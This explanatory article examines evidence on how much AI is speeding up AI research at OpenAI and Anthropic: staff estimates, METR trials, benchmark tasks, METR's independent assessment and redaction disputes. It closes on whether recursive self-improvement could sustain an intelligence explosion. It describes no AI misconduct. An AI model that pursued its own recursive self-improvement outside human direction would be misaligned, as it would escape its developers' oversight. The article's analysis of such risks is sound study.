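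OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, although this measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

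OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total.

### Why a share of tasks is not a speed-up

By the formula for the human bottleneck, research would go 5 times as fast if AI did 80% of the work instantly, but only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) if it did 26%.

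Even 1.35 could be too high an estimate of what Claude's 26% contributes, because people still have to supervise that work. But it also leaves out Claude's help with everything else. A fuller calculation adds up the time that each kind of work still takes. Suppose the 26% goes ten times as fast, another 64% goes 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% doesn't change:

time needed = 0.26/10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10 ≈ 0.55 of the original

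Research then goes about 1.8 times as fast. If the middle group goes only 1.1 times as fast, the overall speed-up falls to 1.4. The result therefore depends heavily on how much Claude helps with work that people still direct closely, which the 26% figure does not measure.

Work that AI doesn't speed up is already causing delays. As Anthropic's engineers merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, and employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so coding agents may not be the only cause.

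After new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI the same month, the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. This suggests that computing power is scarce, since researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that would give more evidence about these limits, such as how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital. For instance, a shift in researchers' time away from coding would show which tasks had become the new bottleneck.

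### Staff estimates and controlled trials

Researchers themselves report much larger gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR later asked employees who were using the company's most capable internal model how much AI increased their productivity. On average, they estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what employees had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

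A twelvefold gain for individuals could fit with a twofold gain for the company. If it applied to 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before, research overall would go about twice as fast. But the individual estimates may also be too high. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

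In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

The tools have changed too much since then for the 19% figure to describe Anthropic's researchers in late 2026. The trial is more useful as evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. A later METR experiment, reported in February 2026, suggested a speed-up, but many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. This makes the result hard to trust, and the same problem will probably make such trials harder to run as developers come to depend on AI.

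### Tests on research problems

Claude does best when someone else has chosen the goal and how to score it. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the original program was, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

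In a broader test, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

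Kirgis and colleagues ran a less structured test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but engineering doesn't seem to have been the agents' main limitation.

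Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment separately. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

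### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models have been improving faster, rather than estimating how much time AI saves.

METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

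Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate later growth, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Epoch's public index is also hard to reconcile with a general doubling. If its trend of 14 points a year for leading models had doubled in October 2025, the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 178, at least 11 points above GPT-6 Astra's score. Anthropic might still have sped up if it had been improving more slowly than the leaders, or if much of its recent progress is in unreleased models. METR's data included unreleased models.

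METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and says that other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model. The card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

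These statements could be consistent with a factor of 1.8, but Anthropic was less sure in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

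Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up might help others go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models.

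### Whether automation has come in steps

Anthropic's way of counting may make the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months look more sudden than it was. A task adds to the 26% only when Claude can do most of it. Claude could get steadily better at many tasks while they stayed at level 3, and then lead a large number of them within a few months. All-or-nothing scoring on benchmarks has the same effect.

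Anthropic reports that the amount of code merged per engineer at the company was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026. It attributes the 2025 rise to Claude running code instead of just suggesting it, and the faster rise in 2026 to models that could work alone for longer. The 2025 rise came partly from the software around the model, so it isn't good evidence of a sudden gain in the model's own ability.

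Other measures rose quickly, but not all at once. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, as judged by another copy of Claude. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for about three times as many hours as people worked.

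Some apparent steps may come from the release schedule. Anthropic's researchers may have had a series of smaller improvements where the public saw one large one. METR's report lists three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. thezvi notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but this no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

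### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can make research faster without starting an intelligence explosion, because further improvements get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loop is "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating by itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

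METR's later findings may put the threshold closer than that. In the chain-reaction model, where each improvement leads to k more, a doubling of the pace corresponds to k = 0.5, so the feedback would have to become twice as strong to reach the threshold of k = 1. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times, it would have to become 4.3 times as strong at the low end and 1.5 times as strong at the high end. But this calculation assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and ignores shortages of computing power, so the real gap is probably larger.

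In a September essay urging companies to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He and Cunningham's group could both be right, since feedback can begin well before it is strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic had said in *When AI builds itself* that AI could not yet design its own successor without people, and that AI capable of doing so was not inevitable.

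A paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, published the same month, has more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark had already put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Pachocki also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

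Pachocki and Clark have a financial interest in how people see their companies, but they also see evidence that outsiders don't. That evidence may matter, because outsiders seem to have underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

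The remaining disagreement is largely about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.
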